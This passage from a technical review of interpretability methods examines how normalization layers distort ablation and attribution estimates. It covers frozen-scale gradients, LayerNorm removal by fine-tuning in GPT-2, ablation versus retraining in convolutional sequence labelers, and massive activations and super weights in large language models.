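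Two other results from the same experiment support this reading. The main runs used zero ablation, which tends to change the scale more than other replacements do. When the researchers used average outputs instead of zeros, the AUC was 0.974 without any freezing. A smaller disturbance of the scale could explain this, but they did not test that. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. Removing these matched sets recovered the backups with an AUC of only about 0.40, which is worse than chance, so a general disturbance of the model is evidently not enough to make the backups stand out.

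The evidence still covers only one circuit in one small model. Eight heads count as correct, and even the standard ranking placed only four of them in its top eight. AUC measures how well a method orders the heads, so a higher AUC does not show that effect sizes measured with normalization frozen are more accurate.

### Freezing in the backward pass

Attribution patching replaces the second run with a gradient, and there the same correction means treating σ as a constant when computing the gradient. The model's actual output stays the same. Using the length ‖*x*‖ as the divisor, the gradient of normalized coordinate *i* with respect to stream coordinate *j* is

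∂(*x*ᵢ/‖*x*‖)/∂*x*ⱼ = δᵢⱼ/‖*x*‖ − *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/‖*x*‖³

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise. The second term describes the change in the divisor, and freezing deletes it.

Deleting the first head changes the two-coordinate stream from (4, 3) to (0, 3). The table gives the effect of this deletion on two later components and shows what each version gets right.

| Later component reads | True change in its input | Ordinary gradient estimate | Frozen gradient estimate |
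|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −0.8 | −0.288 | −0.8 |
| Second coordinate | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient predicts little more than a third of the drop in the first coordinate. Normalization removes the overall length of the stream, so the gradient is zero along the stream's direction, and the deleted contribution pointed mostly that way. The frozen gradient predicts this drop exactly, because nothing else writes into the first coordinate, but it leaves out the rescaling of the second coordinate entirely. A frozen gradient can therefore estimate a component's total effect better than the ordinary gradient does, even though it omits part of that effect.

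*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in relevance patching, which has the same form as attribution patching but takes its gradient from layer-wise relevance propagation. That older technique divides a model's output among the parts that produced it, layer by layer, and is meant to keep the total constant. Normalization can break that conservation, so one rule treats the normalization scale as a constant. Other rules treat the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's activation function as constants, and another halves the gradient where two signals multiply each other. Relevance patching needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

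They compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object, in eight models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did clearly better on the residual stream, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. On a subject–verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, circuits from RelP were about as faithful as circuits from integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps (ten here) and so takes more compute.

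The scale could change in the benchmark activation-patching runs, so the total effects they measured included paths through the scale. RelP ignores those paths but still matched the total effects well. This suggests that the paths contributed little to the pattern of effects on this task, although a correlation would not reveal a uniform error in the size of the effects. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the normalization rule, because RelP also changes how attention and activation functions are handled.

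A frozen gradient also depends on which run supplies the constants. Jafari and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt. Li and Subramani use RelP in the other direction, inserting clean activations into a corrupted run, so their scales and attention weights come from the corrupted prompt. If the two prompts produce very different scales, the same component can receive different scores depending on which prompt is used for the gradient.

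Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply this idea to tracing how a model reaches its output on a single prompt. The nodes are features, patterns of activation that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and they come from a more interpretable substitute for the MLP blocks. The method fixes the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run. Each feature then affects later features linearly, so the strength of an edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the contributions to a feature add up to its input. The graph therefore omits any effect a feature has by changing the normalization scales or redirecting attention.

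### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed map

Frozen normalization needs a new set of recorded scales for every input. Baroni and colleagues instead gave the model a single permanent scale for each normalization. They replaced LayerNorm with

FakeLN(*x*) = γ ⊙ (*x* − μ)/σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is the average scale across tokens, taken from the training batches and fixed at the moment of replacement. The map no longer depends on the length of the individual stream, so changing one contribution cannot rescale the others.

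Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them gradually while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the normalization before the first MLP block at step 20, then those before the other MLP blocks, one every two steps. They then did the same for the inputs to the attention queries and keys, followed by the inputs to the values. Treating the value inputs separately made the process more stable. They replaced the final normalization at step 104 and continued training to step 300.

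They also added a penalty for differences in scale between token positions, because a single divisor suits the model only if its streams have similar lengths. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 small but failed on larger models. The whole run for GPT-2 small used about 157 million tokens, whereas Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had needed 500 million for the same model. Heimersheim's method raised loss by 0.05 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

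The fair comparison is with a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. The table gives the average loss on unseen OpenWebText, where lower is better.

| Model | Control with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

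An increase of 0.067 means the model gives the correct next token about 6.5% less probability, as a geometric average. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

The version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm failed rarely but severely. Its average loss on the Pile was 130, against 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. In each one, the failure began at a character such as a tab or form feed, in a combination absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on some later tokens reached the hundreds of thousands or more. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

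A likely reason is that nothing limits the logits any more. With LayerNorm, doubling the length of the final stream leaves the logits almost unchanged, whereas with a fixed divisor it roughly doubles them. This also matters for ablation, which can produce a stream that did not occur in training. Without LayerNorm, the model cannot rescale that stream to its usual length.

### Two estimates with LayerNorm gone

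A model without LayerNorm makes it possible to measure how much error normalization causes in common methods. One such method is direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the model's output weights while reusing the recorded final scale. Let *r* be the final residual stream, *c* the component's contribution to it, and *L* the direction that raises the logit of the correct token. With the linear parts of the normalization merged into the weights,

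direct logit attribution = ⟨*c*, *L*⟩/σ(*r*)

direct effect = ⟨*r*, *L*⟩/σ(*r*) − ⟨*r* − *c*, *L*⟩/σ(*r* − *c*)

The second formula removes the component and lets the scale recompute. Baroni and colleagues treat it as the true value.

The 49% gap reported earlier for the attention heads of GPT-2 small is therefore the average error of direct logit attribution, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error was 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. It must be zero in that model because the two formulas are identical when σ is constant.

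The 49% figure does not necessarily apply to other studies, because Baroni and colleagues measured single logits and deleted each head's entire output, and both choices tend to make rescaling more prominent. A circuit study that uses logit differences and replaces outputs with averages would probably find a smaller gap. Calling the gap an "error" also assumes that the researcher wants the recomputed effect. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect with the scale fixed, so by that definition direct logit attribution was already exact.

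Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching in the same way. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, replacing the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching is known to do badly on such patches, and researchers had often blamed LayerNorm. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors across token positions in the control model and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive difference would mean that removal had helped. The average difference across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), which shows no consistent change.

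If division by the scale had been the main source of error, removing it should have made the estimates much better. The remaining candidates are the model's other nonlinear operations. In a summary of the work, Baroni and colleagues name the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, and the MLP blocks. A gradient measured at one point is a poor guide to what happens when a large patch moves attention to another token or switches a neuron on. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large patch, and it changes the input to every later component. The fine-tuned model may also have come to rely more on these other operations, which would hide some improvement, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

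Removing LayerNorm alone did not improve attribution patching on the residual stream, where RelP made its large gains, so RelP's rules for attention and activation functions probably account for much of those gains. GIM, a related gradient method, also freezes normalization, with mixed results across models. Freezing the scale in a gradient is reasonable, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main fix for attribution patching.

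### A function that freezing hides

The main objection to both corrections is that some components affect the output by changing the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues tested this with three confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues had studied earlier. They replaced the activation of each neuron, all in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium, with its average over the dataset. Each replacement raised the loss in the original model, but the effect was weaker in the fine-tuned control and absent in the model without LayerNorm.

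The neurons had hardly changed. The same three stood out in all three versions, with large output weights and a nearly equal influence on every token's logit. They still wrote long vectors into the residual stream, but the model without LayerNorm no longer became less confident when the residual vector was longer. Ablating all three together in the original model changed the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3% and the loss by only 0.1%. The same ablation changed neither quantity in the model without LayerNorm.

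Freezing the final scale in the original model would hide these neurons in much the same way. How much this matters depends on the behaviour under study. A neuron that brings all the logits closer together does not change whether the model ranks Mary above John, so leaving it out of that circuit is defensible. But in a study of how the model expresses uncertainty, freezing the scale would remove the mechanism the study is meant to find.

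It is better to run each ablation both with and without freezing the normalization scale than to treat the frozen result as the correct one. If the two results agree, we can rule out the scale as an explanation. If they differ, the scale is involved, but we still don't know whether changing it is part of the component's normal role or a side effect of the ablation. Replacing an activation with its average, as in the neuron experiments, helps distinguish these two possibilities.

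### Is the fine-tuned model still the same model?

Another objection to removal is that a circuit found in a fine-tuned model may not exist in the original. There is some evidence of continuity, since the losses are close, the same confidence neurons are identifiable, and activation patching results on the "Mary and John" prompts looked very similar in all three versions of GPT-2 small. Baroni and colleagues themselves advise caution about using the new models as stand-ins, because the internals are similar but not identical.

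In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's residual stream jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on unequal scales encouraged this change, but the change also appeared in runs without it. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token also fell, from 55% to 45%. Removing LayerNorm therefore altered two other kinds of shared state, massive activations and attention sinks, so a circuit that involves the first token may well differ between the two models.

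Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium more confident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small, its entropy fell to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, the version without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than the fine-tuned control, so removal does not always cause overconfidence.

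Because of these differences, a circuit found in one of the new models is only a hypothesis about the original GPT-2, and testing it still requires an intervention in the original. The new models are well suited to testing a method, because a researcher can compare the same procedure with and without a changing normalization scale.

### Models newer than GPT-2

The published measurements of LayerNorm removal come from GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims more narrowly that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance "in these models." In the accompanying slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and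 Pythia, a family of open models from 2023.

The amount of fine-tuning data needed to remove normalization grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which suggests that removal is practical for larger models. But the larger versions of GPT-2 already required a lot of tuning of the training settings, and some runs failed when gradients exploded. Many newer models also use RMSNorm, and some place normalization at additional points, so the order and timing of removal that worked for GPT-2 may not carry over. Freezing avoids these problems because it doesn't change the model's weights. Jafari and colleagues applied it, as part of RelP, to Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-2B.

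Another option is to train new models without normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) replaces it with the function erf(ω*x* + *s*), an S-shaped curve with learned parameters ω and *s*, applied to each coordinate separately. This outperformed LayerNorm and RMSNorm on tasks that included images, speech and DNA sequences. Such a model has no shared divisor, so a change in one coordinate cannot rescale the rest. However, ablating one component could still change the apparent importance of others, because the function is nonlinear and components usually write to many of the same coordinates. If one component has already pushed a coordinate to the flat end of the curve, another component's contribution there has almost no effect until the first is ablated.

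## Ablation compared with retraining when normalization spans the sequence

Ablating a component with and without frozen normalization gives two estimates of its contribution, but comparing them cannot show which is closer to the real one. Checking that requires a reference from outside the ablated network. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, used a second network trained from the start without the component. If accuracy is much lower after deleting the component than in the network trained without it, the deletion may have removed something else as well.

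The networks are convolutional sequence labelers, which assign a label to every position of a long input. A convolution computes each output from a fixed window of nearby positions. The receptive field is the span of input that can reach one output through the convolutions. Later layers usually enlarge it by leaving wider gaps between the positions they read, which is called dilation. Engineers commonly treat the receptive field as all the context a model has.

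That assumption fails if normalization pools its statistics along the sequence. A transformer computes its normalization scale separately for each token, but GroupNorm and InstanceNorm, two methods common in convolutional networks, compute one mean and one scale over all positions. Every position then receives a summary of the whole input, however narrow the convolutions are. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues had already shown in *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) that information can travel beyond the receptive field this way. Tian measured how much this information helps the model and how it affects ablation.

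### Many tiny terms

Let *S* be the set of entries that a normalization layer pools over, |*S*| their number, and μ and σ their mean and standard deviation. The output at entry *t* is *z*ₜ = γ(*x*ₜ − μ)/σ + β. Its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, has the entries

∂*z*ₜ/∂*x*ₛ = (γ/σ) · [δₜₛ − (1 + x̂ₜx̂ₛ)/|*S*|], where x̂ = (*x* − μ)/σ

and δₜₛ is again 1 for *s* = *t* and 0 otherwise. For two different entries only the fraction remains, and it shrinks as |*S*| grows. The GroupNorm layers in Tian's main network pool over 8 channels and 4,096 positions, or 32,768 entries, so a typical cross-term is about 0.00003 of the direct term.

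The cross-terms sum to exactly minus the direct term, so they do not cancel one another. This is because adding the same constant to every entry raises μ by that constant and leaves σ unchanged, so *z*ₜ stays the same and the derivatives in each row must sum to zero. In a numerical check with 256 entries, the direct term was 0.9766 and the cross-terms summed to −0.9766, although their average size was 0.0046.

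A researcher who perturbs one position at a time will see almost no effect at the other positions and may conclude that no path connects the positions. Deleting a whole block changes every position at once, so the tiny effects can add up.

The task determines whether the path proven by the Jacobian carries useful information. In Tian's simplest task, with two possible labels, the pooled mean of the input is a linear function of the share of positions that have each label, plus noise. If labels come in long runs, most positions in a sequence have the same label, so this share nearly determines the label at every position. With an expected 0.09 label changes per sequence, a network with a receptive field of nine positions reached an accuracy of 0.967. The best possible accuracy is about 0.548 from nine positions alone and 0.976 from the whole sequence.

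### Deleting the blocks or never having them

The ablation experiments use genetic data. A simulator splices together chromosome segments from two populations, and the network labels each position with the population it came from. The task gets harder as the populations become more alike. Tian repeated the task with artificially spliced segments of real human chromosomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, taken from people of European ancestry in Utah and Gujarati Indians in Houston.

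The full network has nine residual blocks and a receptive field of 2,049 positions. The first block alone covers nine. Tian estimated the contribution of the other eight in two ways:

- For ablation, delete the eight blocks from the trained network and test what is left without further training. Each block adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer, so this is the same as zero ablation.
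- For retraining, train a one-block network from scratch on the same data with the same random seeds.

In both cases, the effect is the drop in accuracy from the full network. Tian removed the blocks as a group because, when only one block is deleted, the others can compensate and make it look unimportant.

With statistics pooled along the sequence, ablation lowered performance in simulation by 0.3511, averaged over five difficulty levels, and retraining lowered it by 0.0423, so the drop from ablation was 8.3 times as large. On the human data the drops were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1. The second ratio is imprecise because the retraining drop has a standard deviation of 0.0105 across three runs. Moving that drop up or down by one standard deviation gives a ratio of about 10 or 38.

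Ablation and retraining would disagree somewhat in any network. Retraining lets the weights adapt to the missing blocks, so performance drops less than it otherwise would. Self-repair offsets some of this difference by reducing the drop in the ablated network. To find out how large a gap these ordinary effects produce, Tian kept the task, architecture, data and seeds the same and changed only the normalization. The table gives the performance drops at one difficulty level.

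| Statistics pooled over | Normalization | Retraining cost | Ablation cost | Ablation ÷ retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and length | GroupNorm | 0.0452 | 0.4099 | 9.1 |
| Length | InstanceNorm | 0.0424 | 0.4165 | 9.8 |
| Batch and length in training, fixed averages afterwards | BatchNorm | 0.3687 | 0.4662 | 1.3 |
| Channels | Per position | 0.3741 | 0.4371 | 1.2 |
| – | None | 0.3740 | 0.4249 | 1.1 |

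The ablation and retraining estimates differ by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 when there is no path along the sequence, so adaptation and compensation together produce only a small gap in that case. The factor rises to between 9.1 and 9.8 when the path is present. BatchNorm is a good control because it pools along the sequence during training but uses fixed averages at inference. Its ratio stays low, so the large gap depends on statistics computed from the current input.

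Tian attributes the gap to the normalization layers inside the deleted blocks. Each block has two, so deleting eight blocks removes 16 of the network's 19 normalization layers along with the long-range convolutions. The remaining weights were trained with all 19 and cannot recover the summary from the three that remain, whereas a network trained with one block learns to get it from three. On this account, ablation cuts a path that the rest of the network also uses, and the resulting loss is wrongly attributed to removing the blocks' receptive field.

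### A trend that disappears

Ablation and retraining also disagreed about how the blocks' importance changes with the difficulty of the task. For this comparison Tian removed only the six blocks with the widest gaps, leaving a receptive field of 33 positions, and calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

retention = (accuracy after removal − ½)/(full accuracy − ½)

Retention fell from 0.97 on the easiest task to 0.90 on the hardest when measured by retraining, but from 0.79 to 0.28 when measured by ablation. The ablation results alone would suggest that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks. A shared path can therefore distort comparisons between tasks, even when researchers ignore the absolute size of effects. The ablation estimates also varied far more between seeds, with an average retention of 0.527 ± 0.157, compared with 0.925 ± 0.019 for retraining.

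Tian recommends training the network again with per-position statistics and repeating the attribution. If the conclusion changes, the original figure partly reflected the normalization path. In the table, switching from GroupNorm to per-position statistics moves the performance drop under ablation only from 0.4099 to 0.4371, while the drop under retraining jumps from 0.0452 to 0.3741. Repeating only the ablation would have shown little sign of a problem, so the check also requires the retrained one-block networks.

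### How far the numbers carry over

The factors of 8 and 16 do not apply to standard language models. Per-token normalization keeps *S* within a single position, so its derivatives between positions are exactly zero, and attention is the only route from one token to another. Tian also trained a small transformer on the synthetic task, once with per-position and once with sequence-pooled normalization. The accuracies differed by at most 0.0025, which is unsurprising because attention could already reach the whole sequence. The experiment compared only accuracy and included no ablations.

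Even among convolutional models, the problem may be uncommon. Tian read the released code of thirteen published sequence labelers and found this kind of normalization in two: ASFormer, which divides videos into actions, and the audio front end of pyannote.audio, which identifies who is speaking when. Reading the code was necessary because one model's paper specified a normalization layer that the code created but never applied.

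The effect also needs long runs of the same label. Retraining showed that, with about 0.3 label changes per simulated sequence, the long-range blocks helped networks with per-position statistics 8.3 times as much as networks with pooled ones. At about ten changes per sequence, the factor was 1.3. The human data had only 0.13 changes per sequence, which favors a large effect. All the results come from three seeds, and the human results come from one chromosome and one pair of populations.

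### Whether retraining answers the same question

Saying that ablation overstates a component's importance assumes that retraining measures that importance correctly. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, explain why it may not. Fitting a model with a variable and again without it compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. They call the result algorithm reliance, because it describes how much the fitting procedure depends on the variable. To measure a single model's reliance, they keep the model fixed and scramble the variable's values, which is close to what resample ablation does to a component.

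A circuit is a claim about one trained model. If someone trained GPT-2 small without head 9.9, another head would very probably learn to copy names, and the new model would perform almost as well. Head 9.9 would still copy "Mary" in the existing GPT-2 small. A small drop in performance after retraining without a component shows that training can replace it, but gives little evidence about whether the original model uses it.

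Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) nevertheless give a good reason to retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the first drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images and not from a lack of information. Ablation can similarly push a network's internal state outside its normal range. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that redundant information can hide a feature's importance. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that scores obtained by retraining have a persistent bias connected with blurriness.

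The two questions can diverge widely in language models. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without any loss on tokens that such copying could predict, rather than ablating the heads. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. On 34 tasks that require producing a new answer from a few examples, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. Learning these tasks evidently does not require strong induction heads. The normal model might still use its own induction heads for them, but testing this would require intervening on that model.

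Retraining can also make a part look more important than it is to the finished model. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, found that transformers trained from scratch without explicit position signals did worse than those trained with them. But when the team removed the signals after 14,000 training steps and trained for another 2,000, the model matched one that had kept them for all 16,000. The signals mainly helped the model learn quickly, so training from scratch without them would overstate what they contribute at the end.

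Neuroscientists face a similar conflict between the results of sudden and permanent removal. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes cases in which briefly silencing a brain area severely impairs a behavior, but animals with a permanent lesion of the same area are unaffected or recover within days. In one songbird experiment, the sudden deficit came from an indirect effect on a downstream area, and the behavior returned once that area had adjusted. However, recovery alone doesn't establish whether the lost area was directly involved, because another area may have taken over.

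Tian's results have the same ambiguity. Ablation lowers accuracy by between 0.41 and 0.47 in every row of the table, while the drop after retraining varies. Ablation left accuracy at about 0.55 with GroupNorm and 0.51 with per-position statistics, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the ablation drops had little room to differ. The full GroupNorm network may have received most of its context through the normalization layers in the deleted blocks, as Tian proposes. It may instead have relied on the long-range convolutions, with only the one-block network learning to depend on pooled statistics. In that case the ablation would have measured the full network's reliance on its convolutions fairly accurately.

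To separate these explanations, one could keep all nine blocks of the full network and leave the convolutions running, but replace the pooled statistics in the last eight blocks with values recorded on a different sequence. A large fall in accuracy would show that the trained network depends on the normalization path, and a small one would suggest that the convolutions supply most of its context. Tian reports no such test, so there is strong evidence that pooled normalization can replace the long-range blocks during training, but weaker evidence that it performed their function in the network Tian ablated.

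## Very large residual-stream activations

At the first token, and in some models at a few others, one or two coordinates of the residual stream account for nearly all of the normalization scale, whereas at most tokens many coordinates contribute. Ablating the component that writes those one or two coordinates therefore changes almost everything that later layers read from that token.

### Where the spikes are

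Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When they ran a short sentence through LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 residual-stream values in a middle layer were massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2.

Massive activations, or spikes for short, occur in fixed coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B they occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occupy two other coordinates. In both LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of". These tokens are uninformative, but Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, also found spikes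 at words like "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models.

The size of a spike hardly depends on the text. Over 100 long sequences, the largest spike in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1.1% of the average. For an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

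### How a model writes and erases them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) traces the spikes to individual blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP block of the second layer adds them to the residual stream, and the MLP block of the 31st layer, out of 32, cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The spikes persist between these layers because the other blocks' contributions to those coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

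The writing block can produce such large values because its neurons multiply two readings of the same input. For the normalized stream *h* at a spike token, its output in a spike coordinate *k* is approximately

output*ₖ* ≈ λ*ₖ* (*s* · *h*)²

where *s* is a fixed direction and λ*ₖ* is a very large number that comes from the block's weights. Doubling the input's component along *s* quadruples the output. All the spike coordinates have nearly the same *s*, which explains why they rise together and keep almost the same ratios to one another.

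The first token triggers this mechanism because causal attention lets it attend only to itself. Each early attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and these maps turn it towards *s*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put nearly every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and at least 98.4% of them produced spikes there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also trigger the mechanism, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

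### Why they act as constants

Normalization turns a spike token's residual stream into nearly the same vector regardless of the text. The spike coordinates account for most of the vector's length, so dividing by the length leaves them at a moderate, almost fixed size and shrinks the other coordinates towards zero. Later attention heads compute the token's key and value from this normalized vector, so a head that attends to the token adds almost the same vector to the stream each time, much like a bias term in a linear layer.

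Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this interpretation by changing the spikes only in the layer where they first appear, then letting the rest of the model run. Setting four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower accuracy. The model's performance evidently depends on the spikes being present, but hardly at all on how they vary between texts.

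They also trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every attention head to serve as an explicit bias. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations, which supports the idea that these activations store constants for attention. However, the change does not prevent massive activations in every model. When Owen and colleagues applied it to a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without the change.

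### How one coordinate sets the weight of the others

Suppose that one coordinate at the first token is 1,000 and that all the others together have a length of 30. The total length is

√(1000² + 30²) ≈ 1000.5

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm without its learned weights rescales the whole vector to a length of 64. With the spike present, the other coordinates have a combined length of only 1.9 after normalization. If the spike is removed, normalization rescales them to a length of 64, about 33 times as long. In the earlier examples, ablating one head enlarged the remaining contributions by 2% to 5%.

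The spike also keeps ordinary ablations at that token from changing the scale much. Deleting a contribution of length 10, at right angles to the rest, enlarges what remains by about 0.005%, compared with 6% without the spike.

A study of video generation provides independent evidence. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, examined transformers that produce video by gradually removing noise. For a spike of size *A*, and with *E* as the sum of the squares of the other coordinates, they derive the factor by which the spike shrinks those coordinates after RMSNorm:

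ρ(*A*) = 1/√(1 + *A*²/*E*)

With *A* = 1,000 and *E* = 30² = 900, ρ is 0.03, which matches the 33-fold change above. The same formula holds approximately for LayerNorm, with *E* measured after subtracting the mean.

The formula follows from the definition of normalization, so the experiment is better evidence of how later blocks respond. Cheng and colleagues changed the spike coordinate at selected tokens in one block of a video model and measured what the next block wrote to the stream, across 100 pairs of generated videos. Erasing the spike raised the attention and MLP outputs at those tokens to 1.3 to 1.5 times their usual size. Setting it to 2.5 times the largest value found at any token roughly halved both. At other tokens, the MLP outputs hardly changed, but erasing the spike raised the attention outputs by 7% and enlarging it lowered them by 11%.

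These changes are far smaller than 33-fold, but the spikes in this model are also smaller, with the largest at about 45 rather than in the thousands. The experiment also shows that a spike directly rescales only its own token, and that the change reaches other tokens when they attend to that token.

### Deleting coordinates and single weights

Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment on many more models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

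| Model | Unchanged | Spikes set to zero | Spikes set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the spikes with their averages does no harm in any of these models, so the spikes behave as constants. But only some of the models depend on them, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which. Models whose spikes rise and fall abruptly tend to degrade more when the spikes are removed, but Gemma-7B, the worst case in the table, does not follow that pattern.

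Deleting a single weight can severely damage a model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) linked very large activations to individual weights, which it named super weights, in the matrix through which an MLP block writes to the residual stream. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment of deleting these weights. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B made perplexity too large to compute and reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951.

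In five other models, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they chose these weights by size, and the largest weights need not be the ones that produce activation spikes. In the models that collapsed, they used positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for such spikes. The null results show that the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance, but the five models may still have super weights elsewhere.

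A test that compares a few fixed answers can miss much of the damage to a model's general ability to predict text. Deleting two weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A circuit study that compares only "Mary" with "John" might underestimate the damage in the same way.

### When an ablation hits the writer

The first layer's MLP block writes the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed this block's output at the first token only. The massive activation disappeared, and no later layer concentrated its attention on the first token. The representations of different tokens also stayed more varied. Their entropy, which drops to 0.02 bits in the normal model, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the ablation.

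Suppose a researcher zero-ablates this block while looking for the circuit that completes the Mary sentence. At the first token, normalization scales up whatever remains, so later heads compute a different key and value from it. Heads that placed most of their attention weight there now place more on other tokens and copy more from them. Their outputs at the last position change, and the logit difference may well fall. The block would appear just as essential to arithmetic or translation, even though the spike it writes doesn't encode names, numbers or foreign words.

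Freezing the normalization scale would not solve this problem, because the large constant would still be missing. With the divisor held at 1000.5, the other coordinates would keep their normal length of 1.9, but later heads would receive a vector with about 3% of its usual length. A more precise control is to ablate the block and then restore only the spike coordinates at the first token to their recorded values. If most of the damage disappears, the block's main contribution was the constant. The remaining damage is a better estimate of the block's role in choosing the name.

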